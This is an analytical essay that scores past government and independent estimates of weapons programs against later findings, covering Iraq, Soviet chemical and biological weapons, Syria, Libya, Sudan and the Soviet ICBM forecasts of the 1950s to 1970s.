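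The government's own analysts had reached a much less alarming conclusion, which appeared more than twenty pages later. They judged that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Without sanctions, it would need at least five years to make enough fissile material itself. If it obtained both fissile material and "other essential components" from abroad, it could build a weapon in one to two years. This British estimate was longer than the institute's and assumed Iraq would get more from abroad, which suggests the analysts did not think Iraq's designers had everything but the fissile material ready. That October, the CIA publicly estimated that Iraq could build a weapon "within a year" if it obtained fissile material from abroad.

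The Iraq Inquiry criticized the government for highlighting the IISS claim in the summary without mentioning that its own view was "very different". It also found that the government had never addressed how likely Iraq was to obtain the material and components.

Prime Minister Tony Blair dropped more of the qualifications in Parliament that day. He said Iraq would need only "a year or two" if it could buy fissile material, and did not mention the other components or the judgment about sanctions. William Hague, a former Conservative leader, then asked whether there was a significant risk of Iraq having a bomb without warning in the next couple of years. He argued that intelligence agencies had underestimated almost every new nuclear power. Blair said he entirely agreed.

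Hague's account of the history had some basis, since Bollfrass later found that governments had underestimated nuclear progress much more often than they had exaggerated it. But a tendency across many countries is weak evidence about one of them, and here it led Hague to treat an estimate that was already too alarming as not alarming enough.

Publishing the dossier also made the error harder to correct, because the British government began to judge Iraq's statements and the success of the inspections against it. Inspectors returned in late 2002. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that in January 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had identified no prohibited nuclear activities. The British government kept its judgments until the invasion that March.

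### The aluminum tubes

The main physical evidence for a revived program was an order for aluminum tubes. In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, Albright (2003) traced the order through the traders involved. Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes, each 81 millimeters wide and 900 millimeters long, made of a strong alloy that can be used for the spinning part of a centrifuge. A trading company in Jordan found a supplier on the internet at about $15 a tube. Australian and American intelligence learned of the order, and in 2001 Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000 tubes.

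The CIA concluded that Iraq planned to use aluminum tubes to build tens of thousands of centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely meant for short-range artillery rockets. Senior officials nevertheless spoke in public as if there were no disagreement. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs".

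Outsiders disagreed about the tubes. David Kay, the former inspector who had co-written the 1992 account of Iraq's calutrons, told the BBC that the orders meant Iraq was "going for a large scale program". Albright called the tubes "a weak indicator", and Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment said they were "by no means a smoking gun", in remarks that the Washington Institute reproduced that month.

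Albright's institute, the Institute for Science and International Security, soon set out its reasons in a draft report obtained by The Independent on Sunday (2002). The tubes' thickness would make them difficult to weld, and Iraq had already switched from aluminum to special steel and carbon fiber by the 1991 war. The institute concluded only that the orders did not show that Iraq had a bomb, was close to one, or had a working centrifuge plant. It did not say that Iraq had no nuclear program.

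These doubts were only partly independent of the government. Albright had been an IAEA inspector in Iraq and knew that specialists inside the American government disagreed with the CIA. Some of them told him they were under pressure to keep quiet. His institute's most useful contribution may have been to make their dissent public, which forced the administration to acknowledge it.

The agencies settled their own position by a vote in October 2002. The CIA won with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services, while the Energy and State Departments dissented. Albright reports complaints that agencies without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it. Senior officials had announced their opinion before the vote.

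The Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Nuclear*, a volume of its report, that the tubes were "best explained" by 81-millimeter rockets. Iraq had copied the rockets from an Italian design in the 1980s and declared the rocket program to the IAEA in 1996, long before the dispute.

One argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was that they were made to a higher standard than a cheap rocket needs. The team traced this to ordinary problems in the rocket factory. The rockets were inaccurate, so in 2000 a committee of 17 tightened the specifications to make the rockets more alike, allowing the weight of the rocket body to vary by only 30 grams. Older tubes had corroded after workers stacked them outdoors, which angered the head of Iraq's military industries, so the engineers asked for protective coatings and careful packing. The factory also demanded twice the precision it needed on one measure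 of even wall thickness, to be sure that the tubes would pass inspection after machining.

The CIA assumed that a buyer's specifications reflect what the product needs. In this case, they also reflected what the engineers thought their boss and the factory's inspectors would accept.

The rocket explanation does not fully account for why Iraq wanted such high-quality tubes. Iraq had earlier used poorer tubes in the same rockets, and shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality Iraqi ones while still trying to import better ones. The Iraqis interviewed also had an obvious reason to deny nuclear work. But the Survey Group reached its conclusion even though its leaders answered to the director of the CIA, which had championed the centrifuge theory. Kay, who led the group at first, had backed away from his claim about the tubes by October 2003.

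An agency could be right about the tubes and still be wrong about the program. In September 2002, the Department of Energy judged in *Iraq* (2002) that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but that other signs showed Iraq intended to revive its nuclear program. The Survey Group found no concerted effort to revive it.

### The claims scored

The Carnegie Endowment's assessment came out before the IISS dossier. In *Iraq's WMD Arsenal*, Cirincione (2002) wrote on August 28 that Iraq "almost certainly does not have nuclear weapons" and would not soon have one unless it obtained fissile material from another country. He relied heavily on the IAEA's 1998 finding that Iraq had no practical means left to make such material, but he also thought Iraq might have secretly rebuilt some nuclear capabilities. In early October, the Institute for Science and International Security similarly argued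 in a report that the inspections of the 1990s meant Iraq had no nuclear arsenal.

The table compares the main nuclear claims with the Survey Group's findings.

| Who | Claim in 2002 | Survey Group's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS | Iraq has no plants to make enough fissile material | No such capability rebuilt after 1991 | Correct |
| IISS | Weapon designers have finished their preparations since 1991 | No design work since 1991 | Wrong |
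| IISS | A weapon perhaps within months of obtaining foreign material | No sign that Iraq had the other parts ready | Untested, probably too short |
| IISS | Keeping its weapons capacities is the regime's core objective | Nuclear ambitions came second to ending sanctions | Wrong |
| Cirincione | Iraq almost certainly has no nuclear weapons | None | Correct |
| Cirincione | Iraq may have rebuilt some nuclear capabilities | No restart found | Too vague to score |
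| Institute for Science and International Security | The tubes do not show a bomb or a working centrifuge plant | Tubes best explained by rockets | Correct |
| David Kay | The tubes show a large-scale program | Tubes best explained by rockets | False alarm |
| CIA | The tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes best explained by rockets | False alarm |
| Department of Energy | The tubes are probably for conventional weapons | Tubes best explained by rockets | Correct |
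| Department of Energy | Iraq intends to revive its nuclear program | No concerted effort to restart it | False alarm |
| British Government | Iraq is almost certainly seeking its own means of enriching uranium | Centrifuge work essentially ended in 1991 | False alarm |

The outsiders in the table generally did better than the governments on nuclear matters, although several of their correct claims were easy to get right. Hardly any specialist believed that Iraq already had a bomb. The harder question was whether Iraq had restarted its program, and the institutes mostly left it open. They therefore avoided a false alarm, but none of them told the public that the program had ended eleven years earlier. Albright later acknowledged that independent analysts, like the intelligence agencies, had used worst-case analyses to fill the gap left by the inspectors. Cirincione, like most experts, was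 wrong about Iraq's chemical stocks.

Suspicion of Saddam's long-term aims had some basis. Senior Iraqis told the Survey Group they assumed he would restart the program once sanctions ended, and two scientists had hidden documents and equipment for enriching uranium. But the IISS was too confident that Iraq's expertise had survived. The government had tried to keep its nuclear scientists by raising their pay and stopping them from leaving, yet the Survey Group found that their knowledge had decayed, and some of the best centrifuge experts had fled.

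### An empty tunnel and a borrowed door

The false alarm at Kumchang-ri in North Korea also began with government analysts. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex there that officials suspected was for a secret reactor or a plutonium separation plant. Outsiders had little chance of checking this, because no company yet sold satellite images with one-meter resolution, and even those would have shown only the entrances and the piles of excavated rock.

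After months of bargaining, North Korea let an American team visit the site in May 1999. The team found an extensive network of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a separation plant, and that its layout did not suit a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit a year later found the tunnels still empty. American analysts had correctly detected a big secret excavation, but the inspections refuted the claim that a nuclear plant was there or under construction. They did not establish why North Korea had dug the tunnels.

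In February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the group that had exposed Natanz in 2002, announced that Iran was secretly running advanced centrifuges under an office complex in Tehran. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly built to keep radiation in. The group opposed the Iranian government, which was then negotiating limits on its nuclear program with the United States and other powers.

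Within a week, Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute had discredited the claim without entering the building. The picture of the door came from the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. The complex belonged to Matiran, a firm that makes identity cards and other secure documents, which gave it an ordinary reason for tight security. The borrowed photograph didn't prove that there was nothing in the basement, but it left the group that made the claim with no credible evidence that there was.

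The group's success with Natanz was a good reason to look into its new claim, but not to believe it without checking. Lewis could check the claim quickly because it concerned a single address and came with a picture. The IISS's assumption about Iraq was harder to check because it concerned what a few scientists might have done in secret since 1991. Showing that it was wrong took an invasion and more than a year of interviews and searches.

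## How well were chemical and biological weapons programs judged from outside?

Outsiders have less evidence for judging a chemical weapons program than a nuclear one, because factories that make pesticides or medicines use much of the same equipment and some of the same ingredients as those that make nerve gas. According to the CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program*, a declassified Cold War assessment, the Soviet Union could have made large amounts of agent with little risk of detection, and had saved years of development by buying whole plants from Western companies. Biological weapons are even harder to detect. A laboratory can grow bacteria for a weapon in the same kind of tank it uses for vaccines, and if it destroys its stock, it can start again from a frozen sample.

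The finished stocks are also compact. A thousand tons of liquid agent takes up less than 1,000 cubic meters, under half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

Chemical and biological weapons also don't need anything as scarce as fissile material. Critics could rule out 3,000 Chinese nuclear warheads because China did not have enough plutonium for them, but nerve gas has no similar limit. Trade in ingredients sometimes helps outsiders identify a program. The Sussex-Harvard CBW chronology's *News Chronology December 1988 through March 1989* records that in December 1988 the press carried an apparent leak from a secret State Department report. According to the leak, West German companies had supplied hundreds of tons of ingredients to a plant at Rabta in Libya. The plant turned out to be a chemical weapons factory.

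### The Soviet chemical stockpile

In January 1984 a British defense minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had over 300,000 tons of chemical agent (Hansard, 1984). Two years later he gave about the same figure for nerve agent alone (Hansard, 1986). In December 1987 the Soviet government announced that it had no more than 50,000 tons and rejected Western speculation that ranged from 250,000 to 700,000 tons (*Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*, Los Angeles Times).

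Russia declared about 40,000 tons in 1997, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires members to declare and destroy them. The British figure was at least 7.5 times the declared amount, and the top of the range was 17.5 times that amount. The Soviet government's upper limit was only 25 percent above it.

The stockpile may have shrunk between 1987 and 1997, but even if it was 50,000 tons in 1987, the British figure was six times too high. International inspectors watched Russia destroy its declared stock, which took until 2017. This proves the declared stock existed but doesn't rule out an undeclared one. Still, another 260,000 tons would have needed depots, guards and maintenance crews for decades, and no insider has described them.

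These estimates came from governments, and some of the best-informed outsiders distrusted them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised several administrations on chemical weapons, testified to the Senate Appropriations Committee in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted money for a new generation of nerve gas shells (*Binary Chemical Weapons*, 1983). Meselson agreed that it was prudent to assume a substantial Soviet threat, but said nobody knew whether the Soviet stockpile was larger or smaller than the American one. He criticized officials for giving Congress worst-case interpretations based on flimsy evidence. *Chemical Warfare* (1983), a report by Congress's own auditors at the GAO, similarly found that most arguments about chemical warfare had no empirical basis.

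The United States later disclosed a stockpile of about 31,000 tons, as the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Reveals Size of Chemical Weapons Stockpile* reported in 1996, so Russia's was roughly 30 percent larger. Meselson had been right that the evidence couldn't settle the comparison, although he gave no estimate of his own to check for accuracy.

Analysts can estimate a hidden stock by measuring the buildings that might hold it. In a top-secret study, the CIA (1970) identified nine Soviet sites with some signs of chemical weapons activity and calculated that they could hold at most 37,000 to 48,000 tons. The 1997 declaration falls inside that range, partly by luck, because the agency was calculating the sites' capacity and said the evidence would not support a confident estimate of Soviet capabilities. This method can easily produce far too high a figure if analysts assume that every depot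 is full of agent. The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, pointed out that Soviet chemical depots also stored other supplies for the chemical troops.

A rough check on production would also have cast doubt on the higher figures. The CIA believed the Soviet Union was making only a few hundred tons of agent a year. At 500 tons a year, a stock of 300,000 tons would take 600 years to build. Nearly all of it would have had to come from an earlier burst of production, yet as of 1970 the agency had found virtually no evidence of one since the early 1950s. Hidden production was possible because the plants are hard to recognize, but the British figure would have required an enormous amount of it.

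The British government gradually weakened its claim about the size of the Soviet chemical stockpile. In Hansard (1989) a minister dismissed the Soviet figure as unsupported and said the true stock was "several times higher", a claim he repeated in Hansard (1990). By 1992, in Hansard's *Chemical weapons*, he said only that the stockpile was larger than 50,000 tons, which was still wrong if Russia's declaration was complete.

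Western officials exaggerated the tonnage of Soviet chemical weapons, but they and outside analysts knew little about the newest ones, a family of nerve agents later known as Novichoks. The public learned of the work in the early 1990s from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program. The Russian authorities then arrested him.

### Syria, Libya and Iraq

Estimates of smaller stockpiles were wrong in both directions.

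| Stock | Estimate | Later revelation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Over 300,000 tons (Britain, 1984) | About 40,000 tons declared, 1997 | At least 7.5 times too high |
| Syria | About 1,000 tons (Western governments, 2013) | 1,300 tons declared, with more found in 2026 | At least 23% too low |
| Libya | At least 100 tons made at Rabta (Pentagon, 1990s) | About 26 tons of mustard agent | Perhaps 4 times too high |
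| Iraq | Several hundred tons (IISS, 2002) | No usable stockpile | False alarm |

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Outsiders had mostly repeated the official estimate of about 1,000 tons. Syria declared 1,300 tons, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. The error is fairly small, but both figures include ingredients as well as finished agent, so they may not cover exactly the same materials.

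The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, spent more than a decade finding gaps in Syria's declaration. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and says that over 100 more may have been involved. The larger number was based on information from nonprofit researchers as well as intelligence sources, according to The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn*. So outsiders have contributed to the search, but it is too early to calculate how many of their suspicions were right.

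In May 2026, about a year and a half after Bashar al-Assad fell, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria then added another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration, according to its state news agency (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*).

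Nobody can yet say how much this adds to the 1,300 tons. The 42 bombs that inspectors have since seen destroyed belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Nineteen of the OPCW's 26 questions about the original declaration were still open in May, and they concern potentially large quantities of agent. Syria's ambassador to the organization told *Arms Control Today* that he didn't expect a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

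When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tons of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. The Pentagon had earlier said that the Rabta plant made at least 100 tons of mustard and nerve agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred mustard-filled artillery shells and a few bombs that he had hidden through seven years of inspections. They held a little over a ton of mustard, only about 5 percent of the known stock.

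In 2002, outside analysts and governments both wrongly believed that Iraq still had a chemical weapons stockpile. The IISS dossier of September 2002 said that Iraq had probably kept a few hundred tons of mustard agent and the ingredients for a few hundred tons of nerve agent. That October, the CIA estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 tons. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile and judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded, but Iraq had made them all before the 1991 Gulf War.

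Much of the suspicion came from discrepancies in Iraq's records. Iraq said that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document indicated 13,000. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tons of agent. He called them unaccounted for, and many people took that to mean hidden.

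Syria's declaration had gaps too, and some of those did conceal weapons. An outsider reading only the two governments' paperwork would have had trouble telling which one was hiding weapons and which had kept poor records.

### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos reported that aircraft had released colored clouds and that people had then bled, vomited and died. In 1980, U.S. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate that a medical team sent to the region had concluded that someone had used chemical agents. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies were using trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi. The evidence at that point was a leaf and a twig from Cambodia, on which a Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins.

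Many later samples were leaves and stones with yellow spots, which under the microscope proved to be mostly pollen. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, and other scientists noticed that the grains had lost their protein, as happens when bees digest them. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, proposed that the yellow rain was the droppings of giant Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate. In 1984 the two men went to Thailand and stood in a shower of droppings from bees flying too high for them to see.

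Bee droppings don't explain the toxins, but the evidence for the toxins also became doubtful when American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and failed to confirm the original result. An American team also re-interviewed refugees in Thailand and found that several of the most striking accounts were secondhand or changed on retelling. In 1987, Meselson, Julian Perry Robinson and Jeanne Guillemin published these findings from declassified documents.

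Most outside scientists who have studied the yellow spots now accept the bee explanation. The American government never withdrew its charge. Some researchers still think that attacks of some kind took place, because the bees cannot account for the deaths refugees described. Illness and ordinary weapons could account for many of those deaths, but nobody examined the victims in time to find out. The toxin claim was therefore probably a false alarm, while the wider claim of chemical attacks in Laos remains unresolved.

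The CIA complained that European governments had resisted the published evidence, partly because they suspected propaganda and partly because scientists disagreed about it. The Europeans had good reason to doubt the toxin claim.

### The Al-Shifa factory

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, less than two weeks after Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa. American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a compound with hardly any known use except in making VX.

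Journalists who reached the ruins of the Al-Shifa factory found medicine bottles. The factory had been one of Sudan's largest suppliers of medicines, although U.S. officials at first said they knew of no commercial products from it. Engineers and foreign visitors who had been inside described an ordinary plant without special security. Later that year Michael Barletta of the Monterey Institute reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the factory probably had no role in chemical weapons.

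The factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who had samples from the site tested and reported no trace of EMPTA or its breakdown products. Idris had an interest in that result, and the samples were taken after the bombing. But in 1999, after Idris sued, the American government released the money it had frozen in his accounts, and it never published its own laboratory data. It also opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, which might have settled the matter. Some former officials continued to defend the strike.

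A single positive sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that five of every hundred suspected factories make ingredients for nerve gas, and that a test detects 90 percent of those but also gives a false positive, through contamination or a mix-up, at 5 percent of the others. Testing a hundred factories would produce, on average, 4.5 true positives and 4.75 false ones, so a positive result would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a second, independent sample from the same factory also came back positive, the chance that it made the ingredients would rise to about 94 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how informative a repeat test could have been before the missile strike.

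### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet government blamed infected meat.

*Deterring Chemical War*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, treated the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk as a Soviet treaty violation. Matthew Meselson, for several reasons, found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. He was later right that "yellow rain", an alleged toxin weapon in Southeast Asia, was bee feces.

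Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and people elsewhere had caught it from meat. An American physicist who was working in Sverdlovsk at the time told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual. The timing also seemed wrong for an airborne leak, because people kept falling ill for about six weeks and many experts believed that inhaled anthrax developed within days. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, which they traced to contaminated animal feed. Meselson found their account consistent with the medical literature.

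The doctors' account was false. Meselson could not check it, because the KGB had taken the hospital records and he had been unable to visit the city. Earlier American exaggerations may also have made skeptics slow to believe a true charge.

Insiders were the first to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that the Soviet government had set up in the early 1970s to develop biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later estimated that the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies had suspected illegal work but not an effort on this scale. Governments took about 15 years to detect the program, and the public, which did not hear Pasechnik's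 story until the 1990s, took closer to 20.

Neither man had been at Compound 19 during the accident, so their accounts of it were secondhand. The evidence from Sverdlovsk itself was better. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. In 1993 they and an American colleague published findings from 42 autopsies. The victims' chest lymph nodes were bleeding and badly damaged, which is typical of inhaled anthrax.

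By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson had gone to Sverdlovsk with a team of specialists. Guillemin, a sociologist, asked the victims' families where each person had been during the day. The team mapped these places, and most lay in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2, shortly before the first people fell ill.

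Infected meat would not have caused cases in a straight line downwind from a military laboratory. Spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, which explains the late cases. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994 and calculated that the cloud might have contained less than a gram of spores.

### What changed minds

Satellite images did little to settle any of these disputes. The evidence that did came from people who could get close.

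| Case | Evidence behind the mistaken view | What changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet chemical stockpile | Uncertain assumptions about storage and production | Russia's declaration and inspected destruction |
| Iraq's chemical stocks | Gaps in old records | Access after the invasion, interviews |
| Yellow rain | A few positive samples, refugee accounts | Repeat tests, microscopes, visits to Thailand |
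| Al-Shifa | One soil sample | Visits to the ruins, further samples |
| Sverdlovsk | Soviet doctors' account | Hidden tissue samples, defectors, interviews in the city |

Physical samples contributed to both correct and mistaken judgments. The misleading samples were few, and an intermediary had usually collected them where nobody else could go back and check. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the tissue, the map and the wind records came from different people and all supported the same cause.

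In Syria the OPCW now combines several kinds of evidence in the same way. In August 2025 its inspectors sampled rotting, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, revealed a second agent. The OPCW concluded from such tests, interviews with former weapons scientists and Syrian documents that at least four of the places it had visited might have belonged in the original declaration. The documents alone may take years to read, since Syria had handed over about 100,000 of them by October, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

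None of this was possible while Assad's government was obstructing the inspectors. Even when a government cooperates, inspectors can arrive too late. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

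## How well were missile programs judged from outside?

Long-range missiles are in some ways easier to judge than bomb plants or nerve gas, because a country has to fly a missile to find out whether it works. Foreign radars can track the flight, and governments often announce how high and how far the missile went. Outsiders can also count launch vehicles and silos in satellite images and study the missiles shown in parades.

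Outside analysts have to infer how far a missile would fly with a real warhead, how often it would work, how close to its target it would land, and how many more are in storage. Parades are particularly weak evidence, because the host decides what to show. Western analysts prized the annual May Day parade in Moscow, but according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet authorities made sure such events often hid as much as they revealed.

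### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometers. One forecast from this "missile gap" period was that the Soviets would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but they turned out to have four.

Until early 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have working ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right, as Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The agencies changed their forecast to 1958 or 1959 and began to predict a huge buildup.

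US intelligence analysts could see the Soviet missile test flights but disagreed about what they meant. When the Soviets stopped testing for a long period in 1958–59, Air Force analysts concluded that the missile was finished and was being deployed. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, and they were right. The Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of these bulky missiles and wait for a better model.

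The agencies could not see deployed Soviet missiles. In one forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts admitted that they had not positively identified a single operational launch site. They described three possible missile programs of different sizes and estimated when each would threaten American cities and bomber bases.

Many of the forecasts also concerned what the Soviets *could* deploy. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates first gave Congress a figure for what they probably would deploy, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Around that time the CIA predicted 36 missiles by the end of the year, but the Soviets deployed two. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the higher figures by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

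Outside estimates were no more accurate. During these years the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, later the IISS, which published the Iraq dossier, reported that the Soviets had about 100 major missile bases. *Time*'s *Res Rockets* added that each base would have about 15 missiles if Soviet practice resembled the West's, for a total of about 1,500 missiles of various ranges. By 1964, several years later, the Soviets had 709 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and 209 for ICBMs. The estimated number of missiles was over 60 percent higher than the total number of launchers, though some launchers may have had spare missiles. *Time* presumed that the institute had relied on Allied intelligence, so the institute's figure was probably not independent.

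Press estimates of the Soviet ICBM force varied widely. Many American reports credited the Soviets with hundreds of working launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* reported a Washington "guesstimate" of ten missiles, which was much closer to the actual number.

Satellite photographs ended the dispute in 1961. That September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The low end of that range was still more than twice the true number.

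### Then the forecasts were too low

After the missile gap, American forecasts began to err in the opposite direction. The table uses Garthoff's figures for the official intelligence estimates.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast for | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 | mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | mid-1969 | 858 |
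| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

By the mid-1960s satellites were giving the agencies accurate counts of existing launchers, but the agencies misjudged Soviet plans. In March 1963 they saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match the number of American weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). For several years they kept assuming that a smaller force would satisfy Moscow.

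In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter collected all the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers he could find in the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1972. He compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates, up to mid-1972.

The Soviets deployed more than the highest number forecast in 42 of 51 cases. Most of the forecasts were ranges. The midpoint was above the actual number only twice, and the bottom never was. For ICBMs alone, the top of the range reached the actual number in 2 of 11 cases.

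Wohlstetter also showed why officials were slow to notice the errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts every year that an adversary will add 10 missiles, and every year it adds 100. In the first year, the forecast total is 10 and the actual total is 100. By the tenth year, the forecast is 910 and the actual total is 1,000. The forecast now looks 91 percent right because it includes the 900 missiles already built, but it still predicts only a tenth of the new ones. When Wohlstetter set aside the ICBM silos that analysts already knew the Soviets had finished or started, the forecasts averaged about a third of the number actually added, and they were getting worse.

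Many of his 51 forecasts covered the same few Soviet decisions, so they are not independent tests. The series also begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. But some earlier estimates were too low. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, about a third of the number they eventually built.

The count is still strong evidence against the belief, popular among outsiders at the time, that the Defense Department overstated the Soviet threat. Wohlstetter quotes Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, as writing that the department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Other outside advisers said the Soviet buildup was tapering off. Both claims were wrong about the number of missiles in the 1960s.

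In the 1970s the agencies began to overestimate again, this time how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff reproduces, covered 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970. They had predicted 10 too early, 6 accurately and 1 too late. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to replace over 90 percent of their long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent.

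Some forecast totals were correct partly by luck. In the mid-1970s, the range of the agencies' forecasts included the true number of Soviet warheads because two errors offset each other. The agencies expected new missiles to arrive too quickly, but assumed that each new submarine missile would carry about half as many warheads as it did.

### Good counts, bad guesses about accuracy

By then the main American worry was whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy American ones in their silos. Accuracy was much harder to judge than the number of missiles, because an observer who tracked a test warhead to the ground still had to work out where its designers were aiming.

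In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked the American estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defense official. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads should land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 meters, later about 400 | 650–700 meters |
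| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 meters | 350–400 meters |
| Strength of the best-protected silos in 1979 | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |

The Soviet figures for the improved missiles come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometers. An attack on the United States would have required flights of 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers, so the missiles might have been less accurate in war than in these tests.

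A difference of 100 meters or so in accuracy greatly changes a warhead's chance of destroying a silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 250 meters. If half the warheads land within that distance, each has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and two together have a 75 percent chance. If half land within 375 meters instead, the chance is about 27 percent for one warhead and 46 percent for two. An attack on the 1,000 American silos with two warheads each would leave 250 intact in the first case and about 540 in the second.

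The real American estimates were similar to the first case. In 1981 the agencies judged that a well-executed Soviet attack would probably destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. The Soviets developed missiles accurate to 220 meters but did not deploy them until 1988.

An outside panel made the official estimates of Soviet missile accuracy worse. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of critics known as Team B access to secret information and asked them to review its work. Team B argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought, and later official estimates moved toward that view. Podvig's records show that even the earlier estimate had overstated the missiles' accuracy. Team B also expected the Soviets to have 500 new Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had only 235.

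### North Korea: a warning, a bluff and three tests

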